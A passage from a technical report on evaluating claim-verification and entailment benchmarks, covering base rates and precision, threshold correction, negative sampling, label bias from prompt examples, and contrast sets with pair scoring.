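| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 77.2% | 0.663 | 82.1% | 0.694 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that constructed errors are easier to detect. That is clearly true for the trained model, which probably learned to recognise the style of HaluEval's wrong answers. For Claude, the prompted model, F1 is misleading. Claude caught almost the same share of errors on HaluEval and RAGTruth, and the published figures imply that it wrongly rejected about 24% of the good answers on HaluEval and 20% on RAGTruth. Its F1 was lower on RAGTruth because that dataset contains fewer wrong answers, which lowers precision. The evidence that constructed errors are easier to detect is therefore much stronger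 for models trained on them than for prompted models.

Training on constructed errors can still help on other datasets. *FISCAL* (Sharma, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on financial claims paired with source documents, many of which language models had altered so that they no longer supported the claims. The verifier's F1 rose by 19 points on a test built the same way, 11 on FinDVer and 8 on another outside dataset. On FinDVer, though, the figures imply that the verifier rejected about 93% of the false claims both before and after training, so that all of the improvement there came from accepting more true claims.

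*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A detector trained only on errors that a language model had inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers found every error that experts had marked in unaltered reviews. The detector's usefulness also depends on how many correct sentences it flags.

### Natural errors are often partial

Recent models rarely cite a source unrelated to their claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes and used another language model to judge whether the quotes supported the claims. Of the 645 claims for which Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quote, the quotes fully supported 37.8%, partly supported 61.9%, and did not support the other two. For GPT-5-mini, the quotes fully supported 79.0% of 563 claims and partly supported nearly all the rest.

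These mistakes resemble compositionally false claims in that part of the claim is right. But the remaining part may only lack support, whereas Liu and colleagues aimed for contradictions. A quote is much shorter than its source, so some of these claims may be true of the whole document. Even so, a benchmark in which the prominent part of every negative is false would largely miss this kind of mistake.

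Partial support is also hard to label. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic checkers on 2,000 claims written by Reddit's AI search tool. One flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%, but both flagged only 8.7%. Natural errors make a more realistic test, but someone has to decide how much missing support counts as an error.

### Scores for newer models

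The newest models do very well on small alterations when they can compare two versions. In a 2026 competition called SciClaimEval, each claim appears once with its original table or figure and once with a slightly altered copy. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SciTrue* that Claude Fable 5 labelled both versions correctly for 98.2% of the claims. But their method relied on knowing that exactly one version in each pair supports the claim. In development, using this knowledge raised the score of their combined models from 72.2% to 93.5%, so most of the earlier mistakes had come from judging each version separately.

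Natural errors remain harder to detect. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of human-labelled summaries by ten models, is an extreme case. It reported that detectors reached only about 50% accuracy, partly because the set contains only difficult examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini with a purpose-built prompt. This figure is the average of the model's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones.

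Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. It accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims. Its accuracy was 73.8%, averaged over the two labels within each dataset and then over the datasets. That average is imprecise because some datasets contributed fewer than ten unsupported claims. The model did almost no reasoning because the prompt asked for only a verdict. When allowed more reasoning, it still did very little and scored 74.1%. These results measure GPT-6 Astra's performance as a quick checker, not its best possible performance.

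Qiu and colleagues tested models on a longer kind of evidence, records of AI agents' plans, actions and results. They inserted mistakes, such as a misread result, that a model could find only by comparing different parts of the record. The best scores among 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese, with half credit for answering "uncertain". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84% on a separate test of altered facts in short texts, which models had to judge from memory. Both tests used constructed errors, so an error isn't easy to find just because it was constructed.

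## Why do training and test sets contain different shares of negatives?

DOCNLI (Yin and colleagues) and BioNLI (Bastan and colleagues) both have about one negative per positive in their training sets and several in their test sets. The base rate, or share of positives, falls from about half in training to an eighth in DOCNLI's test set and just over a fifth in BioNLI's.

| Dataset | Positives | Negatives | Base rate | Negatives per positive |
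|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOCNLI, training | 466,653 | 475,661 | 49.5% | 1.0 |
| DOCNLI, test | 33,128 | 233,958 | 12.4% | 7.1 |
| BioNLI, training | 8,489 | 8,508 | 49.9% | 1.0 |
| BioNLI, test | 2,000 | 7,126 | 21.9% | 3.6 |

In DOCNLI, the difference comes from the pairs that Yin and colleagues added so that altered wording would no longer reveal the label. Suppose a real summary has n altered versions. Paired with the article, these summaries give one positive and n negatives. The added pairs consist of n positives, one for each altered summary, and one negative, which makes n + 1 of each in the training set. The test set leaves out the n added positives, so one positive remains for every n + 1 negatives. (DOCNLI also includes pairs from other datasets, so its overall ratios differ somewhat from these.)

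In BioNLI, the shares differ because the builders paired training and test abstracts with different numbers of false conclusions. The published counts imply that each of the 16,997 training abstracts appears only once, about half with their real conclusion and half with a false one. Each test abstract appears with its real conclusion and with every false version the builders' methods could produce.

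### Reasons for the difference

An equal split makes training easier. If 99% of the training pairs were negatives, a model could be right 99% of the time by rejecting every pair, and it would see few positives to learn from. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, write that builders balance their datasets "generally for ease of training". In their study, only one of 232,100 random pairs of Quora questions had the same meaning.

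This is probably one reason for the equal splits in DOCNLI and BioNLI, but neither paper gives it. Yin and colleagues wanted real and altered summaries to be entailed equally often, and DOCNLI's equal split follows from that.

One reason to include more negatives in a test set is to have enough examples of each kind of error. With one false conclusion per test abstract, BioNLI would have had about 2,000 test negatives instead of 7,126, and even fewer examples of its rarer kinds. Bastan and colleagues say they wanted varied negatives for evaluation, but they don't explain why the training abstracts get only one version each. They may have thought several near-copies of a sentence would add little to training.

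A builder may also want the test set to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. Mussmann and colleagues give this reason. A program that looks for duplicates of a new question has to compare it with every earlier question, and almost none of them are duplicates. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bastan and colleagues claim that their test ratios match real use. DOCNLI's 12.4% depends on how many altered summaries the builders made, so it is not an estimate of how often summaries are accurate.

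### How precision depends on the base rate

Let b be the base rate, t the share of positives that a model accepts, and f the share of negatives that it wrongly accepts (100% minus its rejection rate). Out of N pairs, the model correctly accepts btN and wrongly accepts (1 − b)fN, so

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

Recall is t, so

F1 = 2bt / (bt + (1 − b)f + b).

The table applies these formulas to a model that accepts 90% of positives and 10% of negatives.

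| Test set | Base rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Same base rate as BioNLI | 21.9% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Same base rate as DOCNLI | 12.4% | 0.56 | 0.69 | 90% |
| One positive in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.002 | 90% |

The model's accuracy on each kind of pair is the same in every row, but in the last row, over 99.9% of the hypotheses it accepts are false.

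Accuracy is no help when positives are that rare. Mussmann and colleagues point out that a precision of 50% would then imply an accuracy of 99.99%. If one pair in 10,000 is positive and the model's recall is r, then on average the model correctly accepts r positives per 10,000 pairs. At 50% precision, it wrongly accepts as many negatives. It also misses 1 − r positives, so it makes one error per 10,000 pairs, whatever its recall. A program that rejects every pair has the same error rate.

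The base rate also affects how hard DOCNLI looks. Yin and colleagues call it "a very challenging task", and RoBERTa's F1 is only 61.2. A model that correctly labelled 86.4% of the positives and 86.4% of the negatives would get the same F1 on this test set, but 86.4 on a balanced one. The paper doesn't report RoBERTa's accuracy on each label, so its accuracy may be less even across the two labels.

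### Normalised AUC

Some papers rank the pairs by the model's confidence and plot precision against recall as they lower the cut-off for accepting a pair, instead of choosing a single cut-off. The area under this curve (AUC) summarises the whole ranking, but it still depends on the base rate, b. A random ranking has a precision of about b at every cut-off, so its area is also about b.

This matters for the Levy/Holt dataset because its subsets have different base rates. In the test data, positives make up 50% of the directional subset but only 17% of the symmetric one. Earlier papers counted only the area where precision was above 50%, and that fixed floor favours subsets with more positives. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* uses a floor that changes with the base rate:

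normalised AUC = (AUC_b − b) / (1 − b).

Here AUC_b is the area under the part of the curve where precision is above b. The paper multiplies the result by 100.

The correction fixes the scores for guessing and for a perfect ranking, but the scores between them still depend on the base rate. Suppose that whenever a model accepts a share r of the positives, it also accepts r² of the negatives. Its precision at recall r is b / (b + (1 − b)r), and the area under the curve is

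b × ln(1/b) / (1 − b).

When the base rate falls from 50% to 17%, the same model's AUC falls from 0.69 to 0.37 and its normalised AUC falls from 0.39 to 0.24.

RoBERTa's scores of 82.9 on the directional subset and 79.1 on the symmetric one are therefore not directly comparable. The symmetric subset's lower base rate probably reduced its score, so RoBERTa may have ranked the symmetric pairs more accurately than the directional ones.

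The area under the ROC curve, which plots t against f, is 0.67 for the imaginary model at any base rate, because neither t nor f depends on b. But it hides differences that matter when positives are rare. Reducing f from 0.1% to 0.01% barely changes the area but can make precision several times higher.

### Moving the threshold

A model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives can accept too many hypotheses when positives are rarer. Many models estimate the probability that the hypothesis in each pair follows, and accept the hypothesis if that probability is above 0.5. Suppose these probabilities are accurate on balanced data, so that pairs scored 0.8 include four positives for every negative. In DOCNLI's test set, there are about seven negatives for every positive. Pairs scored 0.8 would then include about four positives for every seven negatives, so the model should reject them.

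Bayes' rule gives the general correction. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often pairs that look like this one occur among positives than among negatives. After training at base rate b,

p / (1 − p) = [b / (1 − b)] × L.

If only the base rate changes, to b′, then L stays the same and b′ / (1 − b′) replaces the first factor. The hypothesis is more likely than not to follow when the new odds exceed 1, which happens when

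p / (1 − p) > [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − b′) / b′].

With b = 0.5, this simplifies to p > 1 − b′. The threshold therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.88 for DOCNLI and 0.78 for BioNLI. With one positive in 10,000, the threshold is 0.9999.

These thresholds maximise accuracy, but Yin and colleagues score DOCNLI by F1, which is highest at a lower threshold. F1 is twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by the number of acceptances plus the number of positives. Accepting one more pair adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice the pair's corrected probability to the numerator, so it raises F1 if that probability is more than half the current F1. If the best possible F1 is about 0.61, the corrected probability has to exceed 0.31, which corresponds to an original score of about 0.76.

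### When the kinds of negative also change

The correction assumes that the positives and negatives in the test set resemble those in the training set and only their proportions differ. The crude program from the start of this report checks only whether both protein names occur in the premise. It accepts 90% of the positives and every negative with the wrong verb, but no negative with an outside name. Its error rate on negatives would therefore change if the test set had a different mix of these two kinds, and the correction would be wrong.

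Suppose that 10% of the training negatives have the wrong verb and the rest have an outside name. A model that learned the program's rule from equal numbers of positives and negatives would give a probability of 0.9 to any hypothesis whose two names both occur in the premise. That is above DOCNLI's corrected threshold of 0.88, so the model would still accept these hypotheses. In the test set, 56% of them would be true if the negatives had the same mix as in training, but only 20% would be true if half the negatives had the wrong verb. The threshold accounts for the larger number of negatives in the test set but not for the larger share of them that are hard.

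In general, if kind k makes up a share wₖ of the negatives and the model wrongly accepts a share fₖ of that kind, then

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … .

Changing the mix therefore changes f, even if the model and the base rate stay the same.

BioNLI's training and test sets contain different mixes of negatives. Sentences written by a language model make up 8.4% of the training negatives but only 1.7% of the test negatives, while role swaps rise from 48% to 56%. BioLinkBERT's published rejection rates give an f of about 6.9% on the test mix, and would give 11.7% if the test set had the training mix.

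DOCNLI has a similar problem with its positives. Many of its training positives are the easy pairs that Yin and colleagues added only to the training set. A model may give these pairs very high probabilities and ordinary positives lower ones, so raising the threshold to 0.88 could reject many of the positives in the test set.

Bastan and colleagues advise users to adapt the training mix to their purpose, but their experiment shows that this has drawbacks. Their smaller training set contains almost as many model-written negatives as the full one (748 compared with 712), but they make up 27% of it instead of 8%. After training on the smaller set, BioLinkBERT rejected 68% of the constrained sentences, up from 56%, and 68% of the free generations, up from 57%, though the sample of free generations is very small.

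Most of that gain may come from the model rejecting more conclusions overall, whether true or false. The published scores imply that it also rejected about 31% of the true conclusions, up from 22%. Yet its rejection rate for antonyms fell from 59% to 49%. The smaller training set has fewer than half as many antonyms (311 instead of 711), although they make up a slightly larger share of its negatives. It is also a third of the size of the full set, so the change in mix may not explain all of these differences.

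### From balanced data to every possible pair

Mussmann and colleagues tested how models trained on roughly balanced data perform when positives are extremely rare. In one task, the model decided whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and in the other, WikiQA, whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question. Both tasks resemble inference because the model has to judge whether two texts are related in a particular way.

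BERT, RoBERTa and two similar models were trained on the original Quora data, where the negatives are mostly questions on related topics. Their best F1 on held-out data of the same kind was 80.2%. The models were then evaluated on all 8.5 billion possible pairs of test questions, of which about one in 190,000 was positive. Their best average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 2.4%, with the number of errors estimated from samples. It was also 2.4% on WikiQA, where about one pair in 57,000 was positive.

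Much of that fall comes from the large number of negatives. At a cut-off that found 20% of the Quora duplicates, the best model's precision was 3.5%. It wrongly accepted about 240,000 pairs, only about three in every 100,000 negatives.

The choice of training negatives caused the rest of the problem. BERT confidently matched "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" with "How do I solve puberty problem?", and matched a question about what gravy is made of with a sentence about the ingredients of amaretto. The training data contained few completely unrelated pairs, so the models had few examples from which to learn to reject them.

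Mussmann and colleagues labelled any pair not known to be a positive as a negative, so some predictions counted as mistakes were correct. They checked 100 of these apparent mistakes by the best Quora model on their development data. This raised their estimate of its precision only from 8.2% to 9.5%, so mislabelled pairs don't explain the poor result.

To find better training pairs, they used adaptive collection, in which a model helps to choose the examples that it will learn from:

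1. Label the 2,048 most similar pairs, as measured by an untrained version of the model.
2. Train the model on all the labelled pairs.
3. Find the unlabelled pairs about which it is least certain, with probabilities closest to 0.5, and label those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labelling budget runs out.

They simulated the labelling with labels they already had. The procedure selected 232,100 Quora pairs, 38% of which were positive. Average precision rose to 32.5% on Quora and 20.1% on WikiQA.

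But they had also changed the model. To search billions of pairs quickly, they used a version of BERT that encodes each text separately and measures how similar the two encodings are. Trained on the original data, this version scored 15.4% on Quora and 2.2% on WikiQA. The new model therefore accounts for 13 of the 30 points gained on Quora, and the new data for the other 17. On WikiQA, the whole gain came from the data.

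In another comparison, Mussmann and colleagues trained the new model on the same numbers of positives and negatives as adaptive collection had found, but drew both at random. The model scored 19.0% on Quora and 8.5% on WikiQA, compared with 32.5% and 20.1% with adaptive collection. Both training sets had the same ratio of positives to negatives, so the difference must come from which examples the model saw.

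The best choice of negatives also depends on the model. The ordinary version of BERT, which processes both questions together, scored 8.9% on Quora after training on the adaptively collected pairs and 16.4% after training on the random ones. The adaptive procedure had selected pairs that were difficult for a different version of BERT, and these seem to have been less useful for training the ordinary version.

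### Reversed and shuffled word pairs

In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) ran a similar experiment with pairs of words. They represented each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts it occurs in, and subtracted one word's list from the other's in each pair. They then trained a separate classifier to recognise each of nine relations from this difference. One was the relation between a whole and its part, as in (airplane, cockpit).

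The classifiers' test set contained random word pairs as well as related ones. The part-whole classifier had a recall of 0.96 but a precision of only 0.13, because it accepted many noun pairs that have no part-whole relation, such as (series, radio).

They then retrained the classifiers with two kinds of contrastive negative. Reversed pairs swap the two words, giving (cockpit, airplane). Shuffled pairs replace the second word with one from another pair in the same relation, which might give (airplane, kitchen). The training data had equal numbers of true, reversed and shuffled pairs. Precision on part-whole relations rose to 0.95 and recall fell to 0.84.

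The test set was the same as before, so the classifier had learned something that helped it reject random pairs. Shuffled pairs are usually unrelated too, which may be why this training worked when training on related Quora questions did not. Reversed pairs may have contributed less, because a random pair is rarely a true pair in the wrong order, but the experiment doesn't measure the effects of shuffled and reversed pairs separately.

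Recall fell more for some other relations. For collective nouns, such as (army, ants), precision rose from 0.43 to 0.97, but recall fell from 0.74 to 0.41. For words with the prefix "re-", such as (vote, revote), precision was already perfect, and recall fell from 0.29 to 0.13. For hypernyms, F1 fell slightly, from 0.93 to 0.91. Some shuffled pairs may have been true by accident, which would teach a classifier to reject valid pairs.

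Vylomova and colleagues also made sure no word occurred in both the training and test data, then added as many as five random pairs for every related pair. Precision fell quickly for the original classifiers but only slightly for the retrained ones. This follows from the formula for precision, because adding negatives barely lowers precision when f is close to zero.

### The labels of examples in a prompt

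Labelled examples in a prompt can influence a model much as training does, even if the model has had no training on the task. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two biases that such examples cause. Models tend to favour the most common label among the examples (majority-label bias) and the labels of the last examples (recency bias). Regardless of the examples, models also prefer answer words that were common in their original training text.

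Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested how the label mix affects Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. Each prompt contained four examples, and the mix of "yes" and "no" labels varied between prompts. The 200 answers to be judged stayed the same, and human annotators considered 113 of them correct. The acceptance rates by type of answer follow from the published error counts.

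| Examples in the prompt | All answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 73% | 38% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 63% | 46% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 68% | 38% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 94% | 76% |

With mostly "yes" examples, the model accepted far more answers, both correct and wrong. It got no better at telling them apart, since the share of wrong answers it accepted rose at least as much as the share of correct ones. Mostly "no" examples did not lower acceptance by a similar amount. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, where the model accepted 83.0% of answers after mostly "yes" examples and 61.5–66.0% with the other sets of examples.

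Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model is already biased towards "yes", and that "no" examples only offset this bias. But with balanced examples, the model accepted about as many answers as the annotators did, so it doesn't seem to be biased towards "yes".

The evidence is also limited, because there was only one set of mostly "yes" examples and one of mostly "no" examples, and the "yes" set contained a different mix of question types. With a single example in the prompt, accuracy on the first dataset varied by up to 18 points depending on the example. A fair test would need many sets of examples for each ratio of "yes" to "no" examples.

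*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) studied inference itself, using ten random draws of examples. It gave five small open-weight models one labelled example and varied the label. An entailed example usually gave the best results, and the label had a statistically significant effect for most of the models, but not for Mistral 7B.

They also measured the share of predictions that would have to change for the mix of predicted labels to match the true mix. For Llama 3.2 3B on MNLI, this was 26% with no example, 28% with an entailed one and 61% with a neutral one. MNLI's three labels are equally common, so the share would be 67% for a model that always gave the same answer. One neutral example therefore brought the model close to always giving the same answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 1%, 6% and 12%.

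An unbalanced prompt can go unnoticed if the test set is unbalanced in the same direction. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) tested whether models could judge if steps in a chain of reasoning were correct. Between 66% and 95% of the labelled examples were correct steps, and most steps in the test were also correct. In one comparison, a model prompted with the examples rejected 42 of 104 incorrect steps. The paper's own method, given the same examples, rejected 93 and still accepted 95.8% of the correct steps. The paper scores the methods by balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps, which doesn't depend on the share of correct steps in the test.

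### A general preference for yes or no

Models can also lean towards one answer when the prompt contains no examples, and the direction depends on the model. Hasan and colleagues reported results for questions without negation in the benchmark of inferences with words such as "probably". A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 accepted 95% of the valid inferences but rejected only 35% of the invalid ones, while Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 23% of the valid inferences and rejected 93% of the invalid ones. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so these figures describe quick answers.

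When one model is more inclined to accept inferences and another to reject them, the share of positives in the test can determine which scores higher. On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99.4% of the valid inferences and rejected 64.8% of the invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 89.2% and rejected 87.0%. At these rates, Opus would be more accurate on a balanced test, but Sonnet would overtake it on any test with more than about 69% positives. With DOCNLI's share of positives, Opus would have an F1 of 0.63 and Sonnet 0.44.

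The form of a question can also bias a model toward one answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared yes-or-no questions with neutral versions that offered the options A and B. In English, the yes-or-no wording raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models tested are now several generations old.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found such biases in more recent models, using 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas. A "no" can reflect the model's verdict, a preference for the word "no", or a preference for the first or second option listed. The ten models differed in which of these affected them. An inference benchmark that always asks for "yes" or "no" in the same order can't separate these causes, so a high rejection rate may partly reflect the answer format.

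Hasan and colleagues describe a remedy that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021. It measures how strongly a model favours each answer when the input has no content, then divides that preference out of the model's later answers. Like the threshold correction, it multiplies the odds of "yes" by a constant, so neither method can help a model whose answers don't depend on the inference. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no preference for either answer, but it accepted only 45% of the valid inferences and rejected 50% of the invalid ones, partly because it often gave no clear answer.

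## Should a true hypothesis and its false versions be scored together?

A model that answers "yes" to everything gets half of a balanced test right, but it scores zero if the test pairs each true hypothesis with a false version and gives credit only when the model is right about both. Several benchmarks now score models this way so that a general preference for one answer can't raise the score.

### Contrast sets

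Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the experts who build a dataset should also make small edits to some of its test items, usually so that the correct label changes. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. In NLVR2, for example, a model judges whether a sentence is true of two photos, so the photos act as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. One original sentence correctly describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face in one photo. Three false versions change the dogs to cats, the number of dogs to three, or the dogs' colours so that they differ. Another edit keeps the sentence and replaces the photos.

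In the formal definition, x is the original item, x′ is a possible edited version, y′ is the correct label of x′, and d(x, x′) measures how much the two items differ. The local decision boundary around x is the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

which contains every item within a small distance ε of x, with its correct label. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set. A model is consistent on C(x) if it predicts y′ for every pair (x′, y′) in the sample. Gardner and colleagues give no formula for d and rely on experts to judge which edits are small.

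Small edits leave most of an item's artefacts in place. If an expert changes an SNLI premise so that a hypothesis with "sleeping" becomes true, a model that treats that word as a sign of contradiction will label both versions as contradictions and get the edited one wrong.

Adversarial examples do almost the reverse of contrast sets, because they change an item so that a model's answer changes while the correct label stays the same. The editors of a contrast set also work without consulting a model, whereas adversarial filtering tailors the test to one model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues advise against automating the difficult edits, since a program that could reliably change the label would usually need to be able to do the task already. For most of their datasets, an expert needed one to three minutes per edit.

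"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table shows five of the results. Consistency is the share of groups in which the model got the original item and all its altered versions right.

| Dataset | Task | Average group size | Score on original test | Score on edited items | Consistency |
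|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 2.0 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 2.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 3.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 5.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that need arithmetic or sorting | 2.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The fall of nearly 26 points on DROP was the largest of the ten. The edited items weren't much harder for people. When members of the team answered items that others had edited, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets they tried. The models are long out of date, so these results help explain why the method attracted interest but don't show how well current models do.

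### What all-or-nothing scoring changes

If a model guesses each label by tossing a coin, it gets all k items in a group right with probability 0.5ᵏ. If it is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability is 0.9ᵏ.

| Group size | Coin toss | 90% accuracy, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |

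Real errors are rarely independent. With 90% accuracy and groups of five, there is on average one error for every two groups. If each error falls in a different group, half the groups contain an error and consistency is 50%. If the errors fill whole groups, consistency is 90%. The model's errors on BoolQ were heavily concentrated. It got about 98 of the 339 edited questions wrong, all of them in the 29 or so groups, out of 70, that it failed.

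For pairs of one true and one false hypothesis, accuracy and consistency have a simple relationship. As *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a paper on detecting misogyny, points out, a half-right pair earns 50% under ordinary accuracy and nothing under pair scoring. Therefore

accuracy = pair accuracy + ½ × (share of half-right pairs).

One model could reach 75% accuracy by getting both hypotheses right in half the pairs and only one right in the other half. Another could reach it by getting both right in three-quarters of the pairs and both wrong in the rest. The first model gives a true hypothesis and its false version the same answer in half the pairs, while the second always distinguishes them but gets them the wrong way round in a quarter.

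The usual chance level for pairs, 25%, assumes that a guesser is equally likely to accept or reject each hypothesis. A program that ignores the text and accepts each hypothesis with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is only 9% if p is 0.9. A pair accuracy below 25% can therefore indicate a strong preference for one answer.

### Groups of different sizes

IMDb's consistency of 77.8% is for pairs, while BoolQ's 59.0% is for groups of nearly six, so BoolQ's lower figure may be more impressive. Correcting for chance doesn't make scores for different group sizes comparable. If c is the chance level, the corrected score is (consistency − c) / (1 − c). An imaginary model with 90% accuracy would score 0.75 on pairs and 0.58 on groups of five.

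A looser pass mark can even make larger groups look easier. Bastan and colleagues also counted how often models correctly labelled at least 70% of the false versions of a BioNLI conclusion. That rule allows one error among four false versions but none among three, so the imaginary model would pass 95% of the groups with four false versions and only 73% of those with three.

To compare groups more fairly, a builder can draw one false version at random from each group, pair it with the true hypothesis, and average the pair accuracy over many draws. Groups with more false versions are then not at a disadvantage because of their size, although some kinds of false version may still be harder than others.

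### Pairs of claims about novels

In NoCha, a benchmark of claims about fiction, every claim is part of a pair. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, asked readers of recent novels to write a true claim and a similar false one about the same event or character. In an example on NoCha's website, the true claim is that a character cannot reverse engineer a portal despite her skills, and the false one is that she uses her skills to do it. The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time.

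The dataset has 1,001 pairs about 67 books. In 2024, GPT-4o had the best result, with 55.8% of pairs right, and every open-weight model scored below 25%. The lowest score was 3.9%, which a model could get by accepting nearly every hypothesis or rejecting nearly every one. Some open-weight models also had trouble following the instructions. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview later raised the record to 67.4%. That model also dates from 2024, so current models can probably do better.

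Karpinska and colleagues had other readers check 152 claims, and the readers agreed with 97.4% of the labels, counting each claim separately. If their disagreements were independent, their pair accuracy would be about 95%, still far above the models' scores.

Pham and colleagues produced similar pairs automatically. A language model summarized each of 479 older novels and outlined its chapters, then used the summary and outline to write true claims and minimally altered false versions. Training on such claims raised the pair accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, from 51.0% to 73.9% on new claims of the same kind, but only from 24.1% to 32.4% on NoCha.

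They also examined the trained model's errors on 1,000 claims that drew on several chapters. It wrongly rejected 37 true claims and wrongly accepted 97 false ones, and in 95 cases it accepted both the true claim and its false partner. These numbers determine all four possible outcomes:

| | False claim rejected | False claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| True claim accepted | 368 pairs | 95 pairs |
| True claim rejected | 35 pairs | 2 pairs |

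(The main text of the paper mentions 1,000 pairs and the appendix 1,000 claims. The table assumes 500 pairs, which gives a pair accuracy of 73.6%, close to the published 73.9%.)

The model accepted 92.6% of the true claims and rejected 80.6% of the false ones. Multiplying these rates gives 74.6%, so the pair score adds little to them. More usefully, the table shows that the model almost never accepted a false claim while rejecting its true partner. In nearly all the pairs it failed, it gave both claims the same answer. For example, it accepted both that a spaceship's crew explored a planet without landing and that they explored it by landing.

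Altered events accounted for 43% of the 95 cases and altered people for 32%. Pham and colleagues don't compare these shares with how often each kind of alteration occurs in the test, so altered events may simply be the most common kind.

### Keeping the members apart

Pair scoring assumes that a model judges each item without knowing which item it is paired with. This assumption can fail in SciClaimEval, the competition with original and altered tables and figures. Both versions come with the same claim, so a program can easily match them and label one "supported" and the other "refuted". Guessing which is which then gets 50% of pairs right, instead of the 25% that *SciClaimEval* (2026), the paper introducing the dataset, lists as the chance level.

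According to Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*, the six top-ranked systems all used the pairing, and the best two reached a pair accuracy of 98.1%. The best system that judged each item separately reached 73.8%. Comparing that system with one from the University of Southampton shows how much the pairing matters:

| System | Used the pairing | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
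|---|---|---|---|
| TakasuLab | No | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| University of Southampton | Yes | 85.9% | 85.9% |

Southampton's system was no more accurate on single items. It scored 12 points higher on pairs because it gave the two hypotheses in each pair opposite labels, which are either both right or both wrong, so none of its correct answers fell in half-right pairs. Ho and colleagues, who organised the competition, call the visible pairing a shortcoming of their design and plan to remove it. Someone checking a paper has one claim and one table, with no altered version of the claim to compare.

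Even strong models made many errors when they judged each item separately. Bao and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 got 74.4% of the development pairs right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 70.2%.

### What a passed group leaves open

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model doesn't separate true hypotheses from false ones correctly, but passing doesn't show that it would handle every other small edit. They say the same limit applies to any test set.

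Scoring the hypotheses together is seriously limited when a builder makes only one kind of edit. A crude program that checks only for protein names would pass every pair whose false version names a protein that isn't in the premise, and fail every pair whose false version has the wrong verb. Builders who group the hypotheses therefore still need varied false versions.

Scoring a true hypothesis together with its false versions also doesn't remove clues that the edits introduce, such as those that gave away BioNLI's role swaps. SciClaimEval edits the premise instead, so the same claims appear under both labels and their wording gives no clue to the answer. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) uses the dataset for this reason. A consistent hypothesis-only model gives the same answer to both items in a pair, so its pair accuracy is zero. A model could still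 pick up on any traces of editing in the tables and figures.

Requiring a model to label both claims in a pair correctly makes a lucky guess less likely to score, but it doesn't check how the model reached either label. Karpinska and colleagues found that models often gave inaccurate explanations for claims they had labelled correctly.

### One wrong label spoils the group

Mislabelled items distort scores more under group scoring. If a share e of items have the wrong label and these errors are independent, a perfect judge passes (1 − e)ᵏ of the groups of k items. With e at 5%, that is 90% of pairs and 77% of groups of five.

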